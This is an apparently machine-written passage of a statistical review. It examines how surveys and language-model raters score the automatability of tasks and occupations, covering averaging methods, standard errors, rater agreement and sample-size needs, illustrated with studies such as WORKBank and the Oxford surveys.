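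The workers and experts did not always agree, and the final scores depend on how the researchers reconciled their ratings. *ILO Working Paper*, a short summary by the European University Institute (EUI), reports that several generative AI tools served as "impartial arbiters" to balance the differences. Neither this summary nor NASK's gives the weight assigned to each group's ratings.

An AI arbiter can apply the same standard to thousands of tasks, which no committee could. But its impartiality is doubtful, because language models learn from texts that include many confident claims about what AI can do, and here they judge work they might do themselves. When workers rate a task low and experts rate it high, the reason for the disagreement matters more than a compromise score. Discussion can reveal that reason, but it can also produce agreement only because people tire of disagreeing. Publishing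 the workers', experts' and final scores side by side would let readers judge for themselves.

Many other studies use language models for nearly all of the rating. For *The atomic structure of work* (2026), four models scored 2,087 work activities, and 31 experts helped calibrate the scores on a sample of 100. The models rated the technology's capability from 0 to 3 and the business risk from 1 to 5. The study then combined the two ratings with a bottleneck rule, under which a high risk rules out automation however capable the technology is. This prevents a decisive obstacle from being hidden, as it could be in an average, but a low score may reflect risk rather than a limit of the technology.

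*Global Automation Atlas* (2026) cites evidence that scores can shift substantially when different models apply the same rating scheme. Across 18,739 tasks, its own scores have a correlation of 0.54 with the GPT-4 scores from Eloundou and colleagues. The two sets differ partly because they measure different things, since the *Atlas* covers many kinds of technology. When it counts only the share of an occupation's exposure that resembles large general-purpose AI models, the correlation with a broad version of the earlier scores rises from 0.22 to 0.78.

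Researchers can average the scores from several models, but models trained on much the same text are likely to share mistakes. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) takes disagreement between models into account when estimating effects on the labor market. A simple way to do this is to repeat an analysis with each model's scores in turn. If wages in exposed occupations are falling using three models' scores and rising using the other six, a single average would have hidden this disagreement.

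That study also had the models score 44 broad tasks from a British survey separately for each of 25 groups of occupations, making 1,100 pairs. "Problem solving", for example, received 25 scores. The prompts described the task's purpose in that kind of job and the tools people typically use. This takes the occupation into account without assuming that all of a therapist's tasks resemble therapy.

A model may rank items correctly but score them too high or too low overall. *A Technological Construction of Society*, by Gmyrek, Lutz and Newlands, compared GPT-4's ratings of the prestige and social value of 580 occupations with ratings by people in the UK. The two sets were highly correlated, but GPT-4's scores were generally higher. If models also overrate how automatable tasks are, a list of the most automatable tasks might still be sound, but a claim that 40% of tasks exceed some cutoff would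 not be.

### Averaging up to occupations

Most readers want to know about jobs, so researchers usually average their scores once more. Duckworth and colleagues calculated an occupation's score as

occupation's score = sum of (importance of each activity × score of the activity)

with the importances scaled to add up to 1. They call this a preliminary exploration and leave the proper method to further research. By this measure, air traffic controllers score 2.93 and preschool teachers 1.71.

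The average hides how the scores are distributed within a job. Imagine two occupations, each with four equally important activities:

| Occupation | Activity scores | Average | Activities a machine could do without a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 3, 3 | 2.5 | None |
| B | 1, 1, 4, 4 | 2.5 | Half |

A published table would show 2.5 for both occupation A and occupation B. Yet every activity in A still needs a person, who might work faster with better tools, while in B an employer could automate half of the activities and perhaps merge two jobs into one.

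Scores for exposure have the same problem. Frank and Javadian Sabet (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, use task scores of 0, 0.5 or 1 and describe an occupation's average as the share of its tasks that are exposed. But an average of 0.5 could mean that half the tasks are fully exposed, or that all are exposed only with additional software. In the second case, the share of exposed tasks is either 0% or 100%, depending on whether tasks that need the additional software count as exposed.

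Weighting activities by importance can also mislead, because importance isn't the same as time. A nurse's response to a cardiac arrest may count for more than the charting that fills much of her shift. If charting is easy to automate, the importance-weighted average will understate how many hours a machine could save.

The choice of weights matters again when researchers average occupations into larger groups. Duckworth and colleagues weight occupations by employment, while Frank and Javadian Sabet, in one of their analyses, weight every occupation in a group equally. Suppose a group consists of a million clerks, whose occupation scores 3.5, and 10,000 specialists, whose occupation scores 2.0. Weighting by employment gives an average of 3.49, which describes the typical worker, while weighting equally gives 2.75, which describes the typical occupation.

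Caveats also tend to get lost when ratings are combined into one score. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) points out that the scores from Eloundou and colleagues concern what a language model of early 2023 could do with tasks in an American database. The original paper states these limits, but *AI Exposure Scores* notes that they are not always repeated when the scores are reused. A single figure per occupation is easy to copy into a study of another country or a later year, and the figure alone doesn't show which model or database it was based on.

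The averaging in the Oxford technical survey is also partly circular. The model predicts scores for activities from the characteristics of the occupations that perform them, and the average then turns those predictions back into scores for occupations. The result may be little more than a prediction from the occupation's own skills, knowledge and abilities, which is close to what Frey and Osborne produced in 2013 without rating any tasks. Duckworth and colleagues' averages range only from 2.29 to 2.96 when they group activities by kind of work, but from 1.72 to 3.40 when they group occupations. Some of the difference arises because there are nine activity groups and 22 occupation groups, but a model that distinguishes occupations better than activities would produce the same pattern. For any of the 70 surveyed occupations, the experts' ratings of its five tasks are therefore the better place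 to start.

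## Standard errors, agreement and the number of raters needed

A different panel of experts would have rated those five tasks somewhat differently, and anyone comparing two scores needs to know how much ratings vary between panels. The figure that papers often print in brackets after each score usually measures something else, though it looks like an estimate of this variation.

### Four numbers in brackets

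| Number | What it describes | Effect of doubling the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | How much an average rating would vary from one panel of this size to another | Falls by about 30% |
| Spread of raters | How far individual answers about one activity lie from their average | Stays about the same |
| Spread across activities | How far the scores of the activities in a group lie from the group's average | Falls slightly, because each score contains less noise |
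| Model uncertainty | How far off a statistical model's prediction for one activity may be | Usually falls, by an amount that depends on the model |

Duckworth and colleagues print the last two in the same format. They score "Sew clothing or other articles" at 4.00 (0.72), where 0.72 is the model's uncertainty about that activity. They score physical and manual activities as a group at 2.96 (0.45), where 0.45 is the standard deviation of the activities' scores, roughly their typical distance from 2.96. Sewing and bricklaying would still have different scores if ten thousand experts had rated them, so readers can learn almost nothing from the 0.45 about how precise the 2.96 is.

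The standard error of a panel's average is

standard error = s ÷ √n

where s is the standard deviation of the answers and n is the number of raters. Suppose 13 experts rate a task on the Oxford scale. Three answer 2, six answer 3 and four answer 4. The average is 3.08, the standard deviation is 0.76 and the standard error is 0.21. With a panel this small, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.2 standard errors either way, from 2.6 to 3.5. Halving the standard error would take four times as many experts.

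### When the same people rate many activities

The formula assumes that ratings are independent. That is reasonable when 13 different experts rate one task. It fails when researchers average over many tasks and count every rating in n, because some people rate everything high and others low. A second rating from the same person therefore adds much less information than a rating from someone new.

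If each person gives m ratings, and two ratings by the same person have a correlation of ρ beyond what the tasks themselves explain, the true variance of the overall average is larger than the formula's by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect. The 156 Oxford technical experts gave about 29.5 ratings each. The paper doesn't report the correlation between ratings from the same expert, but if it were 0.2, which is only a guess, the factor would be 6.7. The 4,599 ratings would then be worth about 690 independent ones, and the standard error of their average would be 2.6 times what the formula gives. Collecting more ratings from the same experts would barely reduce it.

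The problem also affects Shao and colleagues' analysis of which workers want automation. Their statistical model includes an effect for each task but none for each worker, so it treats four ratings by one accountant as if they came from four accountants. Workers with a doctorate rated their desire for automation 0.236 higher than the comparison group, with a standard error of 0.113, which is just statistically significant. If a worker's ratings correlate at 0.3, the standard error should be about 0.16, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The difference for workers with more than ten years of experience would still be significant after the same correction, but by a smaller margin.

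Using the same raters for two activities helps when comparing them. If the same 13 experts rate both, a strict expert lowers both averages, and her strictness cancels out of the difference. Researchers can therefore calculate the difference between each expert's two ratings and apply the formula to those differences. For an average over many activities, they can calculate one average per rater and apply the formula to those averages, provided that everyone rated a comparable set. If they didn't, researchers can use a computer to repeatedly draw random panels from the list of raters, keeping each person's answers together, and measure how much the result varies.

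### How O*NET reports its own ratings

O*NET, the database that supplies the surveys' tasks, reports the precision of its ratings more fully than the surveys do. Workers rate how important their tasks are and how often they do them, and the *Task Ratings* file lists each result with its sample size, standard error, 95% confidence interval and an indicator of whether precision is low. In one example row, 53 film and video editors rate a task's importance at 4.66 out of 5 on average, with a standard error of 0.13 and an interval from 4.41 to 4.92.

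In another row for the same task, 51.34% of 52 respondents report doing it hourly or more often. The simple formula for a percentage would give a standard error of 6.9 points, but the published figure is 8.4. The published figure is larger because O*NET's researchers first sample workplaces and then up to eight workers per occupation within each one. Colleagues share equipment and procedures, so their answers tend to be alike. According to the statement on statistical methods in O*NET's *2024 OMB Clearance Package* (2024), the standard errors account for this clustering and for respondents' unequal weights.

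O*NET's *Appendix 2. Item Rating Level Statistics* advises users to consider suppressing a worker-based estimate if any of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than ten people answered.
- Everyone gave the same answer and fewer than 15 people answered.
- The standard error is more than half the size of the estimate.

The second condition covers unanimous answers, for which the formula is misleading. If six people all answer 5, s and the standard error are both zero, even though six answers are too few to remove all uncertainty. The third condition matters mainly for percentages. On a scale of 1 to 5, ten independent raters can't disagree enough to trigger it, even if half answer 1 and half answer 5.

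Some of O*NET's ratings of skills and abilities come from panels of eight analysts instead. O*NET's *Appendix 1. Item Rating Level Statistics* sets a stricter limit for these ratings, a standard error of 0.51. Above that, the 95% interval extends more than one full step from the average.

O*NET seeks 20 responses per occupation to each of its three types of questionnaire and accepts a minimum of 15. All three include the task questions, so task ratings usually come from at least 45 people. With 15 to 25 respondents, half of the averages on five-point scales have an interval of ±0.6 or less, but one in ten has an interval wider than ±1.0. O*NET considers this adequate for describing occupations in general, but it would be too coarse to distinguish two tasks that differ by half a point.

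These figures don't measure how closely the people who answered resemble those who didn't. Between 2020 and 2022, 39% of eligible workplaces took part, and 48% of the employees selected in them responded. O*NET adjusts its weights for nonresponse, but a standard error measures only the variation from random sampling. This limit applies more strongly to WORKBank and the Oxford surveys, which did not draw random samples.

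### The Oxford healthcare scores

Frühwirt and Duckworth print an "uncertainty" after each score, which comes from their model. On automatability, healthcare workers' highest score is 2.57 (0.46), for entering patient data into computers, and their lowest is 1.75 (0.41), for diagnosing neural or psychological disorders. To see how clearly the model separates the two, divide the gap by the combined uncertainty:

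(2.57 − 1.75) ÷ √(0.46² + 0.41²) = 0.82 ÷ 0.62 = 1.3

This calculation assumes that the brackets are standard deviations and that the two errors are independent. The first assumption may be wrong, because Duckworth and colleagues label the same kind of bracket "var", for variance, the square of the standard deviation. If these brackets are also variances, the combined uncertainty is √(0.46 + 0.41), or 0.93.

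| Highest and lowest scores | Gap | Gap in combined standard deviations, brackets as standard deviations | The same, brackets as variances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatability: 2.57 (0.46) and 1.75 (0.41) | 0.82 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Desirability: 3.74 (0.42) and 1.56 (0.37) | 2.18 | 3.9 | 2.5 |

The figures in parentheses are probably variances. Both papers give the technical experts' score for counseling clients on mental health as 1.38 (0.70), and the earlier paper labels that column "var". The healthcare paper prints its own uncertainties in the same format, and GPflow, the software behind both models, returns variances by default. But the label could be a mistake, so it makes sense to check that a conclusion holds either way.

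The conclusion about desirability holds whether the figures in brackets are standard deviations or variances. Healthcare workers want help with maintaining medical equipment far more than with examining mouths and teeth, and the chance that the model has these two in the wrong order is below 1% either way. For automatability, the chance that even the top and bottom activities are in the wrong order is about 9% if the brackets are standard deviations and 19% if they are variances. With a typical uncertainty of 0.45, two activities would have to differ by more than a full point for their order to be 95% certain, and no pair differs by that much. The healthcare workers' ranking of 191 activities by automatability is therefore mostly guesswork, although broad groups of activities may still differ.

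A second comparison supports this. The 191 automatability scores have a standard deviation of 0.18, while the average uncertainty of a single score is 0.45. If the model's uncertainty estimates are accurate and the figures in brackets are standard deviations, its predictions capture about 14% of the variation between activities, compared with about 34% for the technical experts' scores. If the figures in brackets are variances, both percentages are lower.

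The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because the same panel and model produced all the scores. If the two errors in the example had a correlation of 0.5, the gap would grow from 1.3 to 1.9. But activities at opposite ends of a list tend to have little in common, so the model is less likely to make the same mistake about both.

Shared errors have the opposite effect when comparing panels. Frühwirt and Duckworth report that technical experts' scores average 2.54 and healthcare workers' 2.26, a difference that would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times. A probability that small presumably comes from a test that treats the 191 activities as independent evidence. But if the technical panel happened to include a few enthusiasts, they would have raised the scores of many activities at once. Judging the difference between the panels requires knowing how much the average would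 change with different experts, which the published figures don't show.

### How reliable WORKBank's averages are

For WORKBank, Shao and colleagues publish what is needed to work out a standard error. Their model divides the variation in workers' desire for automation, after accounting for characteristics such as income and attitudes to AI, into two parts. Differences between tasks have a variance of 0.066, and everything else, including differences between workers who rate the same task, has a variance of 1.254. The intraclass correlation is the first part's share of the total:

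0.066 ÷ (0.066 + 1.254) = 0.05

Shao and colleagues call this "small-to-moderate" and take it as confirmation that tasks carry a real signal. It does suggest that one worker's rating says very little about the task. An average says more, because individual differences partly cancel out. With n ratings per task,

reliability = 0.066 ÷ (0.066 + 1.254 ÷ n)

Reliability is the share of the variation in published averages that comes from real differences between tasks. It is also the expected correlation between the averages of two separate panels of the same size.

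| Ratings per task | Standard error | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 19 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| 76 | 0.13 | 0.80 |

Shao and colleagues don't report how many ratings each task received, but the average is at most about 8.3, which is the 7,016 ratings collected before they dropped any occupations divided by the 844 tasks that remained. If the 1,500 workers who stayed in the sample rated as many tasks each as the others did, the average is about 7.4.

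The decimals in an average sometimes show how many ratings it is based on. Bioinformatics scientists' average desire to automate work with genomic databases is 4.17. Ratings are whole numbers and only 11 of these scientists took part, so that average must come from six ratings. Public safety telecommunicators' average for maintaining files on emergency calls is 4.67, which with ten participants means three, six or nine ratings. Shao and colleagues released the database in July 2025, so anyone can count the ratings behind a particular score.

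A typical WORKBank average would get a warning flag under O*NET's first rule. The top-ranked task, scheduling appointments with clients, would also be flagged. Every tax preparer who rated it answered 5, for an average of 5.00, but only ten tax preparers took part, and O*NET flags unanimous answers from fewer than 15 people.

Unreliable averages are most misleading at the extremes. The top of a noisy ranking includes both tasks that really are unpopular with the people who do them and tasks whose few raters happened to favor automation. A better estimate moves each average toward the overall mean, which is close to 3, in proportion to its unreliability. This lowers the estimate for the genomic databases, which had six ratings, from 4.17 to about 3.3, and the estimate for the tax preparers' appointments from 5.00 to at most 3.7.

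The cutoff at 3 has a similar problem. If reliability is 0.30 and scores follow a bell curve around 3, about a third of tasks will land on the wrong side of the cutoff by chance. A second panel would put only about 60% of tasks on the same side as the first, compared with 50% if tasks were sorted at random. The overall figure of 46.1% of tasks above 3 is less affected by these errors, because errors in both directions roughly cancel out near the middle of the scale.

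Errors from noisy ratings don't cancel out at higher cutoffs. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* counts the tasks in each broad group of activities whose ratings average at least 3.5. With WORKBank's variances, only about 3% of tasks would truly have an average that high, but noise would push about 15% over the cutoff. Averaging all the ratings in a group before applying a cutoff would largely avoid this problem.

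The reliability estimate of 0.30 may be too low, because task averages in WORKBank are more spread out than these variances predict. With eight ratings per task, about 2% of tasks should average 4 or more and about 2% should average 2 or less, but the actual figures are 7.11% and 6.16%. Many tasks may have only three or four ratings, in which case their scores are even less reliable than the table suggests. Or the true variance between tasks could be larger than 0.066, because that figure excludes differences the model attributes to workers' characteristics, which vary between occupations. If all the extra spread is real, reliability is about 0.6, and roughly a fifth of tasks still score on the wrong side of 3.

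Comparisons between tasks within one occupation may also be more reliable than the model implies, because the 1.254 includes differences in how keen individual workers are on automation in general. Those differences cancel when the same bookkeepers rate both tasks. Fitting a model with an effect for each worker could estimate how much more reliable these comparisons are.

### The "high-signal" tasks

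Shao and colleagues address the concern about reliability with a second analysis, limited to tasks whose ratings varied less than the median task's and whose average rating was further from the overall mean than the median task's. The 238 tasks that met both conditions had an intraclass correlation of 0.405.

Both conditions select tasks on quantities used to calculate the correlation. Keeping tasks whose raters happened to agree lowers the variance within tasks, and dropping those near the middle raises the variance between them. The correlation must therefore go up, even if the selected tasks are no different from the rest. The table shows roughly what the same filter would produce with bell-shaped ratings.

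| Ratings per task | Result if tasks differ as much as the full model estimated | Result if tasks do not differ at all |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.21 |

Selection alone would produce roughly the reported 0.405 if tasks had five or six ratings each, so that figure is not evidence that the original 0.05 was too low.

Shao and colleagues also note that the filter barely changed how tasks divide among their four combinations of high or low desire and high or low capability. For example, the share of tasks high on both went from 43.13% to 41.60%. This is reassuring about the overall shares but not about the placement of any particular task, because the filter removes tasks from both sides of the middle about equally. The shares would therefore stay similar even if chance had decided each task's side.

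A fair version of the test would split each task's raters at random into two halves, select the high-signal tasks using one half's ratings, and calculate the correlation using the other half's. Tasks that stood out by luck in the first half would then score closer to the middle in the second.

### How far the experts agree

For WORKBank's AI experts, Shao and colleagues report Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that allows for raters who scored different tasks. *MedTutor* (2026), which uses it for radiologists' ratings of an AI teaching tool, gives the formula:

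alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement

Observed disagreement is how much raters differ about the same task. Expected disagreement is how much two ratings picked at random from the whole set would differ. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) explains that alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for systematic disagreement.

Suppose two experts rate four tasks on a five-point scale:

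| Task | First expert | Second expert | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| D | 5 | 3 | 4 |

The observed disagreement is the average of the last column, 1.5. Across all 28 pairs of the eight ratings, the average squared difference is 4.57. Alpha is 1 − 1.5 ÷ 4.57, or 0.67. Squaring the differences treats the steps of the scale as equal, but a version of alpha for ordinal scales uses only the order of the answers.

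An alpha above 0.80 is usually considered strong, and one from 0.67 to 0.80 acceptable, according to *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025), a study of automatic emergency braking. WORKBank's experts reached 0.539 for the capability of AI agents and 0.511 for the human involvement a task requires, both below the acceptable range. Not everyone applies these thresholds strictly. *MedTutor*, for example, calls an alpha of 0.661 "good".

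Alpha also depends on choices unrelated to how well the raters judged. *MedTutor* merged the five answers into three before calculating alpha, counting 1 and 2 as one answer and 4 and 5 as another. Doing the same with the four tasks above would raise alpha from 0.67 to 0.87. Alpha is also lower when a panel rates only similar tasks, because the expected disagreement is small and the same minor disagreements count for more. WORKBank left out most physical work, on which the experts would have agreed easily, and this probably lowered its alphas.

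WORKBank's review process probably also raised its alphas. At least two experts rated each task independently, and "additional reviews" then ensured that the standard deviation of its ratings was no more than 1. The paper doesn't say whether reviewers changed ratings or added new ones, or whether the alphas were calculated before or after this step. If they were calculated after it, the reviews had already removed the worst disagreements. In the example, if a review changes the second expert's rating of task D from 3 to 4, alpha rises from 0.67 to 0.84, although only one of the eight ratings has changed.

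Adding experts only until the ratings agree well enough would have a similar effect. *EvoCowork* (2026), a test of AI on office tasks, avoids the problem by calculating alpha on the independent ratings, before its raters settle their differences. Until Shao and colleagues publish alpha for their experts' independent ratings, it is safest to treat 0.539 and 0.511 as upper limits on how far the experts agreed independently.

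Even so, the experts agreed far more than the workers did. For ratings like these, alpha and the intraclass correlation are nearly the same, so the workers' 0.05 can be compared with the experts' 0.539. If the experts' figure is right, the average of two experts has a reliability of about 0.70, and the average of four has a reliability above 0.80. Reaching 0.80 with workers would take 76 of them. The workers' low agreement means that a task's average describes few of the people who do the task, but it isn't necessarily a flaw in the survey, since workers were reporting their own wishes.

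The Oxford papers report no alpha for either panel. Frühwirt and Duckworth suggest their model was more certain about healthcare workers' scores because those workers agreed with each other more, but they also mention that the ratings covered the relevant activities better. Reporting alpha for both panels would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

### How many raters to recruit

The number of raters a survey needs depends on how its readers will use the scores. The figures below are based on the variation in ratings among WORKBank's workers. A survey of technical experts would need fewer raters because experts agree more.

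| Aim | Raters needed |
|---|---|
| Estimate one task's average to within ±0.5 | 20 |
| Estimate one task's average to within ±0.25 | 77 |
| Rank tasks with a reliability of 0.8 | 76 per task |
| Detect a half-step difference between two tasks, with different people rating each | 79 per task |
| Detect the same difference, with the same people rating both | 40 in total, if their two ratings correlate at 0.5 |

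The last two rows assume the usual standards, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm.

Collecting 76 ratings for each of WORKBank's 844 tasks would take about 64,000 ratings, nine times as many as Shao and colleagues gathered. At four tasks per person, it would take more than 15,000 workers. Shao and colleagues' 7,016 ratings could instead have covered 92 tasks with a reliability of 0.8. Ghia and colleagues collected 3.6 ratings per task, which would give a reliability of about 0.16 if their workers varied as much as WORKBank's.

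A survey that only needs averages for large groups of tasks can use a few ratings per task, as long as many different people supply them. Fifty workers who rate four tasks each give a more precise average than ten who rate 20 each, although both groups produce 200 ratings. If two ratings by the same person correlate at 0.3, the first group's average is about as precise as one from 105 independent ratings, and the second group's is about as precise as one from 30.

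## Which activities are rated automatable

Nearly every survey rates clerical work as highly automatable, and teaching, counseling and managing people usually score low. The scores for physical work and programming depend on which technology the raters had in mind and when they rated the work.

### Any technology: the Oxford technical survey, 2019

The combined labels of Duckworth and colleagues are more polarized than plain averages. Still, more than half lie within half a point of the mean, so the labels do not form two separate groups.

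The statistical model then moved many extreme labels toward the middle. It lowered the experts' label for processing customers' bills or payments from 4.0 to 2.55 and raised their label for collecting dirty dishes from 1.0 to 2.49. The model's scores for all 2,067 activities average 2.65, just above the scale's midpoint of 2.5.

| Group of activities | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
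| Physical and manual work | 2.96 | 0.45 |
| Identifying and judging relevant information | 2.88 | 0.48 |
| Administration | 2.79 | 0.55 |
| Complex technical work | 2.70 | 0.52 |
| Processing information and data | 2.58 | 0.56 |
| Communication and interaction | 2.58 | 0.47 |
| Seeking and receiving information for the job | 2.52 | 0.48 |
| Reasoning and deciding | 2.44 | 0.50 |
| Managing, coordinating, developing and advising | 2.29 | 0.49 |

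The groups overlap a lot. If scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen physical activity scores higher than a randomly chosen coordinating activity about 84% of the time, and higher than a randomly chosen data-processing activity about 70% of the time.

Data processing is rated slightly below the overall average, although Duckworth and colleagues name it among the more automatable groups. They were describing a chart that weights activities by employment, and many office workers probably do the most automatable kinds of data processing.

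Physical work ranks first partly because of the model. Experts gave connecting electrical components, cleaning food service areas and arranging tables the lowest possible label, 1.0, and the model raised each of them to about 2.5 or more. It also lowered the label for positioning construction forms from 4.0, which Duckworth and colleagues suspect was unreasonable, to 2.80. The original labels, rather than the model's values, show what the experts thought of each activity.

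The model's highest and lowest published scores are for activities that the experts did not rate. At least eight of the top 25 activities involve fabrics or garments, including sewing clothes (4.00) and cutting fabric (3.93). Other high scores include examining gemstones (4.00), estimating costs (3.92) and routing mail (3.82). The lowest-scoring activities include teaching humanities at a college (1.06), teaching online courses (1.07), choreographing dances (1.19), designing video game features (1.22) and drafting legislation (1.35).

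The fabric scores are probably extrapolated from the sewing machine operators and textile pressers among the 70 surveyed occupations. *Generative AI and Jobs* (Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues, 2025) cites garment production as a case where earlier predictions overlooked how hard it is for machines to stitch soft fabric.

To find out which characteristics affect the scores most, Duckworth and colleagues calculated the average change in the predicted score when one characteristic rises by a point on O*NET's five-point scale and the others stay the same.

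| Raises the score | Change | Lowers the score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications knowledge | +0.16 | Installation skill | −0.18 |
| Clerical knowledge | +0.14 | Programming skill | −0.14 |
| Wrist-finger speed | +0.13 | Technology design skill | −0.14 |
| Number facility | +0.11 | Fine arts knowledge | −0.11 |
| Mathematics | +0.09 | Psychology knowledge | −0.10 |

No single characteristic has a large effect on the rating. Even a two-point rise in clerical knowledge adds less than 0.3. Some of the figures may reflect only a handful of jobs. For example, three of the 70 surveyed occupations are in telecommunications, and two of those are installers, so there is little data to separate the effects of telecommunications knowledge and installation skill.

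Frey and Osborne assumed in their 2013 model that manipulating objects was difficult for machines, but in the 2019 model, finger dexterity raises an activity's score by 0.06 and manual dexterity raises it by 0.03. This is probably because the most dexterous people in the sample worked in factories, where experts thought machines could do a great deal. Creativity and social skills still lower the score, as Frey and Osborne expected.

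### Eight times as much work

Duckworth and colleagues also state that eight times as much work scores between 3 and 4 ("mostly" to "completely" automatable) as between 1 and 2 ("not" to "mostly not" automatable). They count each activity once for every person whose occupation includes it.

Suppose three million people have jobs that include recording sales, which scores 3.2, and 200,000 have jobs that include planning lessons, which scores 1.8. Each band contains one activity, but the higher band counts for 15 times as much when activities are weighted by employment.

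Without the weighting, the ratio would be much smaller. If scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 2.65 and the spread that the nine groups imply, about 26% of activities score above 3 and 11% score below 2, which gives a ratio of 2.3. The rest of the eightfold difference comes from the size of the occupations. Office jobs average 3.30 and sales jobs 3.16, and together they employ about 38 million Americans. Education averages 1.72 and law 1.98, and the least automatable occupations tend to be small.

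The ratio is also fragile, because it compares the two ends of the distribution and leaves out the many activities between 2 and 3. If a slightly stricter panel had scored every activity 0.15 lower, the unweighted ratio would be 1 instead of 2.3. The ratio doesn't measure working time either. A salesperson whose job includes 20 activities counts 20 times, and an activity she does once a month counts as much as one she does all day.

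### Healthcare workers and technical experts, 2019

Frühwirt and Duckworth report that technical experts' scores for 191 healthcare activities average 2.54, while healthcare workers' scores average 2.26. The workers' scores vary much less, with a standard deviation of 0.18 compared with 0.47 for the experts. They range from 1.75 to 2.57, while the experts' scores range from 1.19, for research on how organizations behave, to 3.45, for fitting glasses and contact lenses.

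| Activity | Healthcare workers | Technical experts |
|---|---|---|
| Process medical billing information | 2.57 | 3.31 |
| Diagnose medical conditions | 2.12 | 2.66 |
| Operate on patients to treat conditions | 2.10 | 3.05 |
| Write reports or evaluations | 2.22 | 1.88 |
| Counsel clients on mental health or personal achievement | 1.75 | 1.38 |

Frühwirt and Duckworth conclude that technical experts are more optimistic. The experts' scores are higher on average, but they are lower than the other panel's for about a quarter of the activities, mostly in counseling, teaching and social research. Both panels rate billing near the top and counseling near the bottom, but the experts' scores for the two are much further apart.

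The model could account for much of the difference in spread between the workers' and experts' scores, because it gives activities similar scores when there is little evidence to distinguish them, and the workers supplied far fewer ratings. This smoothing doesn't explain why the workers' average is lower, since pulling scores together need not change their average.

A better explanation for at least part of the lower average is that the panels rated different work. The workers' model predicted scores for billing clerks and technicians from a sample of mostly clinical work, while the experts' sample covered the whole economy, including clerks and factory workers. This difference could have produced a gap even if the two panels agreed about every activity.

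The score of 3.05 for surgery shows how such predictions can mislead. Surgeon is not among the experts' 70 occupations, but surgery requires steady hands, precise control and good depth perception, which all raise scores in the experts' model. The score may therefore reflect factory machinery more than robotics specialists' views on automating surgery. If a few such scores are too high, they make the experts seem more optimistic about medicine than they were.

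In Gmyrek and colleagues' survey in Poland, participants rated how far generative AI could automate tasks from their broad occupational group, on a scale from 0 to 100. People who did a task themselves tended to rate it higher than people who did not, especially if they often used generative AI. Workers' knowledge of exceptions that outsiders overlook could lower their ratings, but these results are some evidence against this as a general rule. The analyses were exploratory, and frequent users may be enthusiasts as well as better informed.

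The same study shows that expertise doesn't always raise ratings either. Gmyrek and colleagues had a second panel review 608 of the tasks. They chose its members for their understanding of jobs rather than their skill in building AI, because they believed technology experts tend to overstate what machines can do in workplaces. This panel consistently lowered the scores for manual occupations, with welding falling from 0.43 to 0.05 on a scale of 0 to 1. But it raised some scores for desk work, such as estimating a household budget, which went from 0.37 to 0.64. The panel saw the workers' average scores before giving its own, so its members may have disagreed with the workers more than these figures suggest.

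The workers in Poland may have rated welding 0.43 because they were thinking of industrial robots instead of generative AI. Knowing the technology helps raters recognize both what it can do and what it can't.

Self-interest is the hardest explanation to test. Healthcare workers' automatability and desirability scores have a correlation of 0.29, as one would expect if people play down machines' ability to do the work they want to keep. But the correlation is weak, and it could also arise because routine work is both easier to automate and less pleasant. Psychologists and therapists also ended up with higher automatability scores for counseling than the experts did, which would be odd if healthcare workers were mainly protecting their professions.

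Part of the 0.28 gap probably comes from the choice of activities, so it is safest not to treat the gap as a measure of how much healthcare workers underestimate technology. Only a survey in which both panels rate the same activities could show how much of the gap has other causes.

### Machine learning: the 2018 rubric

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used their 23 statements to score work activities from 1 to 5 on suitability for machine learning. The scores varied very little across activities.

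| | Activities | Tasks | Occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.47 | 3.47 | 3.47 |
| Standard deviation | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Middle half of scores | 3.25 to 3.70 | 3.25 to 3.68 | 3.40 to 3.50 |
| Full range | 2.38 to 4.48 | 2.38 to 4.48 | 2.78 to 3.90 |

Half of all occupations score within a tenth of a point of each other on suitability for machine learning. The scoring method narrows the range at two stages, so the close scores don't mean that machine learning suits all jobs about equally.

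The first stage is averaging the statements. An activity gets a very high score only if it does well on nearly all 23, and most activities do well on some and badly on others. If the scores on each statement have a standard deviation of s across activities, and any two statements have an average correlation of r, then

standard deviation of the average = s × √((1 + 22r) ÷ 23)

With s equal to 1, the result is 1 if all the statements agree perfectly and 0.21 if they are unrelated. The actual figure of 0.32 would correspond to an average correlation of only 0.06. Statements about data and about physical effort, for example, describe quite different things, and their differences largely cancel out.

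The second stage is averaging the scores of each occupation's tasks, of which there are about 20. If occupations were random collections of 20 tasks, their average scores would have a standard deviation of 0.31 ÷ √20, or 0.07. The actual standard deviation is 0.11, so occupations differ somewhat more than random collections would, but most of the variation is among tasks within the same occupation.

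Brynjolfsson and colleagues make this variation their main finding. They conclude that most occupations include some tasks suited to machine learning but few if any consist entirely of them, so firms will need to redesign jobs to benefit. They report a standard deviation of 0.596 for task scores within occupations, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.31 for all tasks together. The figures in the table imply a within-occupation standard deviation of about 0.29, and the conclusion still holds with that number.

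The highest-scoring occupations are concierges and mechanical drafters (both 3.90), morticians (3.89), and credit authorizers and brokerage clerks (both 3.78). The lowest are massage therapists (2.78), animal scientists (3.09) and archeologists (3.11). Unlike credit authorizers, morticians are not an obvious choice for machine learning. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest that relying on people who aren't machine learning experts may have made the ratings less accurate.

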